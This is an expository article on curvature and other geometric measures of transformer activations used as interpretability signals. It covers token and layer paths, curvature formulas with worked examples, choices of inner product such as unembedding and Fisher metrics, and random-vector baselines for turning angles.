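# Curvature and other geometric measures of language-model activations as interpretability signals

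## What the measures are taken from, and where the idea came from

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it predicts what comes next. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and a series of points forms a path. Geometric measures summarise the shape of that path, such as how far apart successive points are, how sharply the path bends (its curvature), and how many dimensions it fills. Since 2023, several groups in interpretability research, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, have compared these measures with what the model or a human reader does. The measures are appealing because a single number that takes little compute to calculate while the model runs might reveal something about how the model produced an answer.

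### From text to vectors

The models are transformers, mostly decoder-only ones like the GPT series. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the transformer architecture in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Only a few parts of the architecture matter here.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token in the vocabulary has a row in an embedding matrix, and that row is the token's starting vector. The vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 3,072 in Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it runs, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training.

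The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. A layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions: each of its heads gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, and sums transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to those weights. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on a single position. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither block replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to it:

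x(after attention) = x(before) + attention output

x(after layer) = x(after attention) + MLP output

The running vector that collects these additions is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the starting embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, is the usual reference for this view of a transformer.

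In current models, each block works on a normalised copy of the residual vector. LayerNorm, the usual method, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. This division puts all vectors at the same distance from the origin before the learned scale acts. A step that only lengthens the residual vector therefore leaves the next block's input practically unchanged, but a researcher who measures distances on the raw residual stream will record it as movement.

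After the last layer, the unembedding matrix U turns the residual vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The residual vector is usually normalised once more before U is applied. *VISIT* (2023), a study of how information flows through models such as GPT-2, includes this step, but simplified formulas often leave it out. The omission matters for any measure meant to express distances by their effect on the logits.

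### Three different things called curved

If each word in "The old bridge collapsed" is one token, Llama 3.2 3B computes a grid of residual-stream vectors for the sentence. The grid has four columns, one for each token, and 29 rows, one for the starting embeddings and one for the state after each of the 28 layers. Two kinds of path run through this grid.

A token path follows a row, moving from token to token within a single layer. At layer 10, for example, the path goes from the vector for "The" to the vector for "old", then to those for "bridge" and "collapsed". These four points give three steps and two turning angles. A turning angle is the angle between one step and the next, so 0 degrees is straight on and 180 degrees is straight back.

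A layer path follows a column, which holds one token's vector at each layer, from the embedding up. For the token "collapsed", the path has 28 steps and 27 turning angles.

Layer paths and token paths also differ in what a step represents. A step on a layer path is the sum of what one layer's attention and MLP blocks added to the vector, so a bend means that successive layers pushed the vector in different directions. A step on a token path does not correspond to any operation in the network, because the researcher connects the tokens' vectors afterwards. The network never moves the vector for "bridge" to the position of the vector for "collapsed"; each token has its own vector, and information passes between tokens only through attention. A token path may still be informative, since each vector reflects the words before it, but a bend at a word is a relation among three separate vectors.

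The third object is a concept manifold, the curve or surface formed by the activations for successive values of one quantity. To find one for weekdays, a researcher might collect vectors at one layer from many sentences that mention Monday, average them, and do the same for the other six days. The seven averages might form a ring. The order of the points comes from the calendar, and no single text's activations need to pass through them. The curvature of this ring describes how the model arranges the values of a concept, but does not by itself show how the model processed any particular sentence.

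Papers use these names inconsistently. "Trajectory" can mean either kind of path, and "token trajectory" sometimes means the path of one token through the layers, which is a layer path. "Curvature" alone is also ambiguous, so readers have to check whether the index in the formula runs over tokens or layers.

Token paths and layer paths can still be compared on the same text. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, ran English stories through one model, Qwen3-4B, and measured the curvature of both paths around the ends of sentences. Token-path curvature rose shortly before a sentence ended, dropped to its minimum at the last word and then recovered. Layer-path curvature also dropped at the last word. The distance between neighbouring token vectors peaked one word later, at the start of the next sentence. He and colleagues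 suggest that the paths straighten because grammar has narrowed down the possible interpretations by then, but they allow that the sentence-end effects may reflect linguistic properties they did not measure.

### From video frames to words, and from words to layers

The idea that a straight path might be useful comes from vision research. A video is also a sequence of points if we treat the brightness values of all the pixels in a frame as coordinates. Even a simple scene, such as a person walking past a cyclist, follows a strongly bent path in pixel space, so continuing the last step in a straight line predicts the next frame poorly. In 2019, Hénaff and colleagues proposed that the human visual system transforms natural videos so that they follow straighter paths, which would make the next internal state predictable by this kind of linear extrapolation.

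The researchers could compute the curvature of the pixel path directly, as the average turning angle, but they had to infer the perceptual path from observers' judgments. Observers saw three images in a row and had to pick the odd one out. The first and last were different frames of one video, and the middle one repeated one of them. The more often observers succeeded for a pair of frames, the farther apart the two were perceptually. The researchers used the distances among all pairs of 11 frames to estimate the path that best explained the answers. Distances can show that a path is bent because the ends of a bent path are closer together than the sum of the steps between them.

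For twelve natural videos, curvature fell by a median of 23 degrees from pixels to perception. Simulated observers whose internal path had the same curvature as the pixels showed a change of only about 4 degrees, so the method alone does not explain the straightening. The opposite happened with artificial sequences that faded from the first frame to the last, which are perfectly straight in pixel space and never occur in nature. Their perceptual curvature rose by a median of 53 degrees. Simulated observers whose internal path was straight also showed an increase of 29 degrees, purely from estimation error. With a baseline of zero, more than half of the measured increase would therefore have been mistaken for a perceptual effect.

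*Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories* (2021) used electrode recordings from macaques. The animals saw the frames in random order, so here too the experimenters reconstructed the path, by putting the neural responses back into the order of the film. The straightening was weaker in the neural responses than in perception. A later conference abstract, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, tested whether the position of the images on the retina explained this difference, and found perceptual straightening across the whole visual field, with median falls in curvature of 40 to 59 degrees.

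AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, did not straighten natural videos, and Hénaff and colleagues suspected that straightening might arise only in systems that learn to predict. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, applied the curvature measure to them, using tokens in place of video frames. They found that token paths bend less in the middle layers of trained GPT-2 models than in the first layer. Because every activation can be inspected, they could compute curvature directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

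The analogy with vision is weaker when words replace video frames. Two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture, but "bridge" and "collapsed" are different words, and nothing guarantees that their vectors lie on anything like a smooth curve. Only experiments can show whether linear extrapolation is a plausible way to get from one to the other.

Rob Manson's *Curved Inference* (2025) started instead from a theory of cognition as motion through a constrained space, and it cites neither the vision studies nor the 2023 work on GPT-2. Manson measured layer paths, which he calls "token trajectories", in two small models. He interpreted their bends as signs that emotional, moral or other charged content in the prompt was redirecting the model's internal meaning. He also suggested that spikes in curvature might one day serve as real-time warnings of risky output.

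Researchers in both lines of work use the word curvature, but they look for nearly opposite things. Hosseini and Fedorenko are interested in straight paths, because straightness should help prediction, and they treat a bend as what remains when prediction is hard. Manson treats the bend itself as the signal. The extrapolation argument does not apply to his setting, because the model is trained to predict the next token, not the next layer's vector from the last two. Evidence that token paths straighten with training therefore does not support the idea that bends in layer paths carry meaning.

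### Five strengths of claim

The same graph can accompany a cautious claim about these measures or a bold one, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of claim.

A *difference claim* holds that the measure takes different values under two conditions. For example, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* that token paths in Google's Gemma-2-27B straighten much less when the tokens of a text are shuffled. Such differences are easy to find because almost any change to the input alters the activations, and a difference between two sets of prompts doesn't show which of their properties produced it. Shuffling is a relatively good comparison because it keeps the same tokens and changes only their order.

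A *correlation claim* links the measure to behaviour, meaning what the model outputs or how people respond to the same text. In *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026) averaged the turning angle over the last few tokens and compared it with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty. The correlation peaked at about 0.15, which corresponds to roughly 2 per cent of the variation in entropy, so the measure may reveal little about any single token even if the relation is real. A correlation in one task also need not hold in another. Hosseini and colleagues found that on few-shot tasks, where the prompt includes several worked examples before the question, changes in straightening did not track whether Gemma answered correctly.

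An *added-prediction claim* requires the measure to predict better than simpler measures, or to improve prediction when combined with them. The simpler measures include vector length, the distance between neighbouring vectors, word frequency and surprisal (how improbable the word is under the model). King and colleagues report that curvature predicted entropy better than vector length or distance did at the layers where paths are straightest. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that the recent direction of a token path helps predict how hard people find a word, beyond what surprisal predicts. The strength of such a result depends on which simpler measures were tested. If an omitted one, such as word frequency, would have predicted just as well, the result doesn't show that the geometric measure adds anything.

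An *intervention claim* says that changing the measure changes behaviour. King and colleagues shifted one token's residual vector by a fifth of the distance to the next token's vector and let the model continue from there. Changes in curvature accompanied changes in entropy when the shift was along directions in which the path had recently been moving, but not when it was in random directions. They also trained a small GPT-2 with a penalty on curvature, and its predictions became slightly less uncertain without losing overall accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but changing curvature requires changing the vectors, which also carry everything else the model has computed about the text. The experiment therefore shows that those directions affect the output, but it is harder to show that curvature itself does.

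A *mechanistic claim* is the strongest kind. It identifies the internal parts and variables that produce the behaviour, and how they do it. For linear extrapolation, this would require finding the attention heads or MLP blocks that compute the last step and add it on again, and showing that removing them harms predictions in the expected way. Good prediction is not enough to support such a claim. For example, *Trajectory Dynamics* concludes that the model does not use the signal that predicts human difficulty, since at the layer that predicts best, the direction of one step hardly persists into the next. Hosseini and Fedorenko rightly present straightening as a mechanistic hypothesis. Manson leaves open whether anything causally important happens where curvature is high.

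The claims are ordered by how much they assert about the model, but a study need not establish them in that order. King and colleagues, for example, have intervention evidence for a relation whose correlation is weak. The strength of claim needed also depends on its use. Using a measure to flag wrong answers requires added prediction that holds up on new texts and new models, but no account of mechanism. Such an account is needed to support the claim that a model reconsidered the meaning of a prompt at its third layer.

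## How the curvature of a path is computed

Computing the curvature of a path reduces thousands of stored activation values to a single number. The calculation takes only a few lines of code, but nearly every line involves a choice, and different choices can give different values for the same model and text. Some choices also create patterns in the results that can be mistaken for properties of the model.

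### From stored activations to one number

The researcher first runs the text through the model and saves the residual-stream vectors, 116 of them for "The old bridge collapsed" in Llama 3.2 3B. The rest of the calculation has five stages:

1. Choose the points of the token path or layer path.
2. Subtract each point from the next one to get the steps.
3. Choose an inner product, the rule that fixes how to measure lengths and angles.
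4. Apply a curvature formula to each pair of consecutive steps.
5. Average over the path, and usually over many texts.

The two endpoints of a path have no curvature of their own, since a bend needs a step on either side.

The choice of points can affect the measured curvature. Qwen3-4B's tokeniser splits some words into several tokens, so He and colleagues averaged the vectors of the pieces to get one point per word. They counted a punctuation mark as part of the word it is attached to, so the point for the last word of a sentence averages the vectors of the word and its full stop. They found a dip in curvature at these same points, and the averaging may have contributed to it.

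Studies also differ on whether they include the starting embedding in a layer path. He et al. left it out, while Manson included it. Some of Manson's prompts produce their sharpest bend in Gemma at layer 1, and he acknowledges that this may be an artefact of tokenisation, embedding scaling or early normalisation.

Finally, Hosseini and colleagues average the turning angles of a token path over the whole sequence, and subtract the average at a later layer from the average at the first layer to get the straightening. If the mean angle were 110 degrees at the first layer and 98 at the twentieth, the straightening would be 12 degrees. Manson averages κ over the interior layers of a layer path, and also records the largest value and the layer where it occurs. The maximum is useful because the average doesn't show where the path bends. Ten turns of 9 degrees have the same mean as one turn of 90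 degrees and nine of 0.

### The formulas and a worked example

The formulas for a single bend use three consecutive points, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the steps between them, s₁ = x₂ − x₁ and s₂ = x₃ − x₂. Vertical bars stand for length and a dot stands for the inner product. For now, we use the Euclidean inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

The turning angle θ depends only on the directions of the steps:

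cos θ = (s₁ · s₂) / (|s₁| |s₂|)

Hosseini and colleagues use this angle for token paths. *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano, 2025) uses it for layer paths in BERT and related models, which are older transformers that process text in both directions at once.

Some papers use the cosine without converting it to an angle. He and colleagues report 1 − cos θ, which runs from 0 for a straight path to 2 for a complete reversal. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) studies conversations, and each point is the last token of a user's message. It defines "temporal curvature" as cos θ, so a higher value means a straighter path, the opposite of what the name suggests.

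In geometry, curvature is the change of direction per unit of length, so a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r everywhere. Manson estimates it by treating the three points as samples from a smooth curve. His formula needs a parameter for position along the curve, which increases by h₁ between the first two points and by h₂ between the last two. The points and gaps give a velocity v and an acceleration a:

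v = (x₃ − x₁) / (h₁ + h₂)

a = 2(h₁s₂ − h₂s₁) / (h₁h₂(h₁ + h₂))

κ = √(|a|²|v|² − (a · v)²) / |v|³

The square root keeps only the part of the acceleration that is perpendicular to the velocity, so speeding up along a straight line does not count as curvature.

Menger curvature is one over the radius of the circle that passes through the three points. With K for the area of the triangle they form,

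Menger curvature = 4K / (|s₁| |s₂| |x₃ − x₁|)

The length-to-chord ratio R usually describes a whole path. It divides the total length of the steps by the straight-line distance between the path's endpoints, so a straight path has a ratio of 1:

R = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_N|) / |x_end − x_start|

A path through the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1.5, 0.866) has steps (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Both steps have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5, so the turning angle is 60 degrees. With h₁ = h₂ = 1, the velocity is (0.75, 0.433), with length 0.866, and the acceleration is (−0.5, 0.866), with length 1. The velocity and acceleration are perpendicular, so κ = 1/0.866² = 1.33. The triangle formed by the points has an area of 0.433 and a third side of 1.732, which gives a Menger curvature of 1.0. The path is 2 units long and its chord is 1.732, so the ratio of path length to chord length is 1.155.

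The two curvatures disagree because only Menger's formula is exact for a circle. These three points lie on a circle of radius 1, whose true curvature is 1, and the three-point estimate is a third too high. The gap widens as the bend gets sharper, as the values for two steps of length 1 show:

| Turning angle | cos θ | 1 − cos θ | Menger curvature | Three-point κ | Length-to-chord ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
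| 30° | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.035 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.155 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.414 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 6.93 | 2.000 |
| 150° | −0.87 | 1.87 | 1.93 | 28.8 | 3.864 |

As the path doubles back on itself, its chord shrinks, and so does the velocity in Manson's formula. κ therefore grows without limit, while Menger curvature levels off at 2. One bend of 150 degrees contributes as much to an average of κ as about twenty bends of 60 degrees. Manson warns that the three-point method may become unstable where the path turns sharply.

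For a smooth curve, both estimates approach the true curvature as the points get closer together. The points in a transformer can't be brought arbitrarily close, because there is only one state between consecutive layers, the one after the attention block. At large angles, the choice between the two formulas is therefore a matter of convention.

A different weakness of the length-to-chord ratio is that it depends on the number of steps. If N steps of equal length were all perpendicular to one another, the ratio would be √N by Pythagoras' theorem, or about 3.5 for 12 layers and 4.9 for 24. Di Sipio and colleagues followed one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and found a mean ratio of 5.29 in 12-layer BERT and 10.07 in 24-layer BERT. Some of that increase comes from the extra layers alone, and the study's randomised paths also have higher ratios in deeper models. The raw ratio is therefore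 suitable only for comparing paths with the same number of steps.

### Longer steps lower κ by arithmetic alone

If all the points in the example are ten times farther apart, the turning angle is still 60 degrees and the length-to-chord ratio is still 1.155, but κ falls from 1.33 to 0.133 and Menger curvature falls from 1.0 to 0.1. These two curvatures have units of one over length, so they change with the scale of the activations.

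The dependence is easy to derive when both steps have the same length u. With h₁ = h₂ = 1, the velocity is half the chord, and its length is u cos(θ/2). The acceleration is the difference between the steps, and its length is 2u sin(θ/2). The two are perpendicular, so the formula for κ reduces to |a|/|v|²:

κ = 2 sin(θ/2) / (u cos²(θ/2))

Doubling the step length halves the curvature κ even if the path turns by the same angle. A difference in κ between two prompts, layers or models can therefore come from the angles, the step lengths or both.

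Because of how κ is computed, it would have a strong negative correlation with step length even if the turning angles were the same for every prompt and only the step lengths varied. Manson pairs κ with step length (his "salience") across 100 prompt variants and reports correlations of −0.56 in Gemma and −0.89 in LLaMA. He suggests that the model has a "representational budget" that it can use either to move far or to turn sharply. Evidence for this trade-off would have to come from the correlation between step length and turning angle, which the formula does not tie together.

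Manson reports a weak correlation between κ and an angular measure, −0.28 in Gemma and −0.01 in LLaMA. His methods section defines this measure as the angle between consecutive steps in raw coordinates. If he used that angle, κ is only weakly related to how sharply the paths turn in these models. But his results section describes the measure as the deviation between matched steps, which would make the comparison less direct.

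The scale problem also rules out comparing κ across models whose step lengths differ. Manson's mean κ is about 2,000 times as high in LLaMA as in Gemma, but this is little evidence that LLaMA's paths bend more unless the two models' steps are similar in length. Within one model, κ can fall from early to late layers simply because the steps get longer.

The value of κ also depends on the parameter h, which Manson describes as "typically arc length or layer index". The values h₁ and h₂ are both 1 if h is the layer index, and are the lengths of the two steps if h is arc length. Both choices give the same κ when the steps are equal in length, but for steps of lengths p and q, arc length gives a κ that is larger by a factor of (p + q)²/4pq. That factor is 4/3 when one step is three times as long as the other, and about 3 when it is ten times as long. Manson notes that κ is unaffected by affine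 changes of the parameter, which shift it or rescale it uniformly. Switching from layer index to arc length is such a change only if all the steps are equal in length, so a published κ is reproducible only if the paper states the parameter.

### Menger curvature with unit steps is the turning angle again

*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025) treats a model's reasoning as a path and uses Menger curvature because it combines angle and distance. Hosseini and colleagues also report Menger curvature, as a complement to the turning angle, but they first rescale every step to length 1, which removes the distance information.

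Two sides of the triangle are then 1, the third is 2 cos(θ/2), and the area is ½ sin θ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Menger curvature = 4 × ½ sin θ / (2 cos(θ/2)) = 2 sin(θ/2)

because sin θ = 2 sin(θ/2) cos(θ/2). Each bend's Menger curvature is therefore its turning angle on another scale, from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 180 degrees. The averages over a sequence can differ slightly, since the sine compresses large angles, but the second measure contains no information that the first one lacks. Agreement between the two is guaranteed almost entirely by algebra, so it does not count as independent confirmation of straightening.

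Two other measures in the same study do add separate information. Both come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these directions, in decreasing order, the participation ratio is (Σλ)²/Σλ². It estimates how many dimensions the path fills, and equals 5 if the variance is split equally among five directions. Elongation is 1 − λ₂/λ₁, which is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. Connecting the same points in a random order would change the turning angles but not these two measures.

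### Choosing an inner product

An inner product has the form xᵀGy, where G is a square matrix, and the squared length of a vector x is xᵀGx. Setting G to the identity matrix gives Euclidean lengths and angles. If G = AᵀA for some matrix A, measuring with G is the same as multiplying every vector by A and then measuring Euclidean lengths and angles.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives the basic argument against using Euclidean distances and angles on raw activations. Multiplying one coordinate of a layer's activations by 10, then dividing it by 10 just before the next operation, changes the distances and angles at that layer but leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. In the worked example, stretching the second coordinate this way increases the turning angle from 60 to 87 degrees, so the model's behaviour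 does not determine the Euclidean angle.

Independently trained models also agree less on distances between activations than on distances between next-token distributions. Picozzi gave ten models the same texts and compared how the models ranked pairs of texts by distance. The average rank correlation between models was 0.62 for mid-layer activations and 0.88 for next-token distributions.

Euclidean angles are still meaningful, because training produces one particular set of coordinates, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm use Euclidean length in those coordinates. But the angles describe only the trained network in which they are measured, and another network with identical outputs could have different ones.

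Preprocessing can also change how lengths and angles are measured without changing the curvature formula. Before measuring token paths, He and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation across the story. This is equivalent to using a diagonal G with entries 1/σ², so the curvature at one sentence depends partly on the rest of the story. They did not standardise the layer paths, so the sizes of the two curvatures are not directly comparable.

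Manson uses G = UᵀU, where U is the unembedding matrix. Under G, the length of a step is the Euclidean length of the logit change it would cause if the model applied U directly, and the angle between two steps is the angle between their logit changes. Manson presents G as a way to measure meaning and notes that the resulting curvature does not change when the coordinates are rotated. This is also true of Euclidean curvature, but UᵀU has the advantage of giving the same lengths and angles even when the coordinates are stretched, as long as U and the whole residual stream change coordinates together.

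However, UᵀU counts adding the same amount to every logit as movement, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In a vocabulary of three tokens, a step that raises every logit by 5 has a length of 8.7 but doesn't affect the prediction, while a step that changes the logits by (1, −1, 0) affects it but has a length of only 1.4.

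Common shifts can also hide a turn. Suppose one step changes the three logits by (6, 4, 5) and the next changes them by (4, 6, 5). The angle between these changes is about 19 degrees, so the path looks almost straight. Without the common shift of 5, the changes are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The second step exactly reverses the effect of the first, so the true turning angle is 180 degrees.

The correction is to subtract the mean logit change before measuring. For a vocabulary of V tokens, with I for the identity matrix and 1 for a column of ones, this gives

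G = UᵀCU, where C = I − 11ᵀ/V

In practice, the researcher subtracts the average row of U from every row and then computes UᵀU as before. The effect depends on the size of the average row and on how far the path's steps run along it.

Even the centred version gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, including tokens that the model would never choose. The Fisher version weights them by their probabilities p:

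H = Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

Here diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The squared length of a step under H is the variance of its logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change this variance, so a common shift drops out. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For small steps, the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the step is approximately half the squared length. When all tokens are equally likely, H gives the centred ruler, apart from a constant factor that does not affect angles.

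The Fisher ruler has better theoretical support, but it complicates the curvature calculation. It depends on p, so it changes from point to point, and comparing two steps requires choosing which point's ruler to use. The lengths it gives also shrink as the model becomes more certain. When only two tokens are plausible, going from even odds to 99 to 1 makes every step about five times shorter, which raises κ fivefold if the angle is the same. An unusually high κ under this ruler could therefore reflect confidence about the next token instead of a sharper turn.

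A new way of measuring lengths and angles can give the expected results without being the right one. The causal inner product, which is also based on the unembedding matrix, should make the directions of two concepts perpendicular when the concepts can vary independently, and early experiments seemed to confirm this. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that later work weakened this evidence by showing that even random concepts come out nearly perpendicular in spaces with so many dimensions.

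### Early layers and the final normalisation

All of these logit-based metrics apply at the end of the network, where U acts, but a layer path begins many layers earlier. Applying UᵀU to the vector at layer 3 of Llama 3.2 3B measures it by the logits it would produce if the model skipped the other 25 layers. Those layers transform the vector before U does, so a direction with little direct effect on the logits may have a large effect through the later layers, or the reverse.

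The usual way to account for the remaining layers is to use their Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how each entry of the final vector responds to a small change at the earlier layer. The ruler at that layer is then JᵀHJ. Picozzi tested this ruler by making small changes to the activations of 11 models at several depths. In 99 cases, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

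*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much omitting J can matter in steering, where a researcher adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. Wang and colleagues looked for the direction that would change a verb's form, such as "run" to "runs", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) had worked out the geometry for the final layer and left the intermediate layers to future research. Wang and colleagues applied that final-layer ruler H unchanged at earlier layers and compared it with JᵀHJ.

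At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the directions from the two rulers had a median cosine of 0.11, so they were nearly perpendicular. Using H without J caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much disturbance as JᵀHJ in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The differences in Llama-3-8B were not statistically significant. In GPT-2 Small, H also did worse than the Euclidean ruler at three of the four layers.

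This evidence is indirect, since the experiment concerned steering and used H instead of UᵀU. H's disadvantage was also smallest at the earliest layers, where the missing Jacobian should matter most, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Still, the results give no reason to assume that a metric for the last layer is better than a Euclidean one at early layers.

JᵀHJ does not solve the problem completely either. It holds for small changes, but the steps of a path can be large. It also takes a lot of compute. For models with 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues needed an approximation that takes a few hundred partial runs of the model per case, so measuring curvature this way would add substantially to the compute needed to run the model. Most directions also have almost no length under JᵀHJ. In GPT-2 Small, its effective number of dimensions was only 2 to 17 per cent of the total,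 depending on the layer. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which some directions have no effect on the output and JᵀHJ assigns them a length of zero. The turning angle of a step in such a direction is undefined.

Layer paths raise a more basic difficulty. The model computes the vector at layer 11 from the vector at layer 10 and the rest of the text, so continuing the computation from either one leads to the same prediction. The distance between them is therefore zero when measured by their effect on the actual output. UᵀU avoids this only by comparing the predictions the model would make if it stopped at each layer. That comparison is legitimate to study, but it does not measure the step's effect on the model's actual output. Token paths do not have this problem because their points lie at the same layer and lead to different predictions.

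The final normalisation changes the ruler again, and Manson's formula for the logits, Ux, leaves it out. With g for the learned scale of RMSNorm and r for the root mean square of the entries of x, the logits of a Llama model are

logits = U(g ⊙ x) / r

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. This formula has three consequences for the ruler. The scale g stretches some coordinates and compresses others, so U diag(g) should replace U in the formula for G. Because of the division by r, a step in the direction of x itself has no effect on the logits, even though UᵀU gives it a positive length. Finally, a given sideways step changes the logits ten times less if the residual vector is ten times longer. If vectors grow from layer to layer, UᵀU exaggerates the late steps compared with the early ones, and because long steps lower κ, it understates curvature in the late layers.

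A simple remedy is to pass every stored vector through the final normalisation and U, subtract the mean logit, and treat the results as the points of the path. This accounts for common shifts, the learned scale and vector length, and makes κ independent of the overall scale of the residual stream. The point for an early vector still describes what the model would predict if it stopped there.

### Measuring angles on a flattened path

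Researchers often reduce activations to two or three dimensions to draw them, but curvature measured on the drawing can differ from curvature in the full space. Manson initially measured it on maps made with UMAP, a method that is designed to keep neighbouring points together but does not preserve angles. When he compared the angles on the map with those in the full space, the median correlation was 0.47 for Gemma and −0.25 for LLaMA, far below the 0.80 minimum he had set. The negative value means that sharper bends in LLaMA's activations tended to look gentler on the map.

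The error affected his conclusions. He had described LLaMA's curvature as "late and steep" based on the UMAP version, but the curvature calculated in the full space peaked in the early layers. His final results therefore use only the full space.

PCA projections are linear and easier to interpret, but they can distort angles just as badly. PCA keeps the directions in which the whole set of points varies most, and a single step may point mostly in other directions. For example, the steps (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) form a right angle, but dropping the third coordinate turns both into (1, 0), so the path looks straight. The steps (0.2, 0, 1) and (−0.2, 0, 1) differ by only 23 degrees, but they point in opposite directions once the third coordinate is dropped. Di Sipio and colleagues draw their tokens on a PCA plane but show the turning angle by colour, so readers don't have to judge the bends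 by eye.

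## What random vectors and untrained networks produce

A path through unrelated points has an average turning angle of 120 degrees, so a token path that averages 112 degrees is slightly straighter than that. Compared with a straight line, which has an angle of 0 degrees, the same token path seems to bend sharply. Because its average angle is more than 90 degrees, each step also seems to undo part of the previous one. A reading therefore means little without a null baseline, the value that the measure takes when the structure of interest is absent. Hosseini and Fedorenko plot average angles in this range, roughly 110 to 120 degrees, for sentences in GPT-2 XL.

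### Unrelated points and unrelated steps

Suppose we draw three points independently from the same distribution. Let V be its total variance, the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The middle point, x₂, enters the first step, s₁, with a plus sign and the second, s₂, with a minus sign. If we measure positions from the mean of the distribution, products of different points average to zero, and only the middle point contributes to the inner product:

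average of s₁ · s₂ = −V

average of |s₁|² = average of |s₂|² = 2V

The cosine is therefore about −V/(2V) = −1/2, which is a turning angle of about 120 degrees. With many dimensions, almost every turning angle is close to this value, because chance deviations in the individual coordinates largely cancel. The three points form a nearly equilateral triangle with corners of about 60 degrees, and the turning angle is 180 degrees minus the corner at the middle point.

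The average turning angle is 120 degrees even in two dimensions. The corners of any triangle add up to 180 degrees, so if the three points are interchangeable, each corner averages 60 degrees, whatever the distribution. The turning angle at a point is 180 degrees minus the corner there. If a researcher connects the stored vectors of a sentence in random order, the expected turning angle is therefore exactly 120 degrees, provided no two vectors coincide. A component that all the vectors share, such as the topic of the text, makes no difference because it cancels when each vector is subtracted from the next.

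Drawing the steps at random instead of the points gives the other reference value. If each step's direction is independent of the previous one and all directions are equally likely, s₁ · s₂ averages to zero and the mean angle is 90 degrees. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For the base version of BERT, which has 768 dimensions, the angle therefore has a standard deviation of about 2 degrees.

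Independent random points are the natural baseline for token paths, because each token has its own vector. Independent random steps are a better baseline for layer paths, because each layer adds something to the existing vector. In high dimensions, the angle between successive steps is about 120 degrees for independent points and 90 degrees for independent steps. A measured angle of 100 degrees therefore suggests that a token path is unusually straight, but that a layer path tends to turn back.

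### How a path can straighten without heading anywhere

A toy model shows how little it takes to get from 120 to 112 degrees. It is an illustration, not a description of a real network. Each activation is the sum of a slowly wandering part m and a token-specific part e:

xₜ = mₜ + eₜ

The wandering part might stand for the topic or the grammatical context. At each token it takes an independent random step with an average squared length of τ². The token-specific part is drawn afresh for each token, with total variance σ². The same calculation as before gives

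average of s₁ · s₂ = −σ²

average of |s₁|² = average of |s₂|² = τ² + 2σ²

cos θ ≈ −σ² / (τ² + 2σ²)

The average angle is 120 degrees without the wandering part, as for independent points, and 90 degrees without the token-specific part, as for independent steps. An average of 112 degrees requires a ratio τ²/σ² of only about 0.67, and 116 degrees requires 0.28. The wandering part has no persistent direction, since its next step is as likely to go back as forward. A fall from 120 to 112 degrees between two layers could therefore happen just because neighbouring vectors have come to share more slowly changing content. Attention could cause this by mixing information from earlier tokens into each vector.

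Linear extrapolation also works poorly on such a path. If both steps have length u and the turning angle between them is θ, repeating the last step gives a squared error of 2u²(1 − cos θ), while predicting no movement gives u². Extrapolation is therefore better only when the turning angle is below 60 degrees. At 112 degrees, its squared error is 2.75 times that of predicting no movement.

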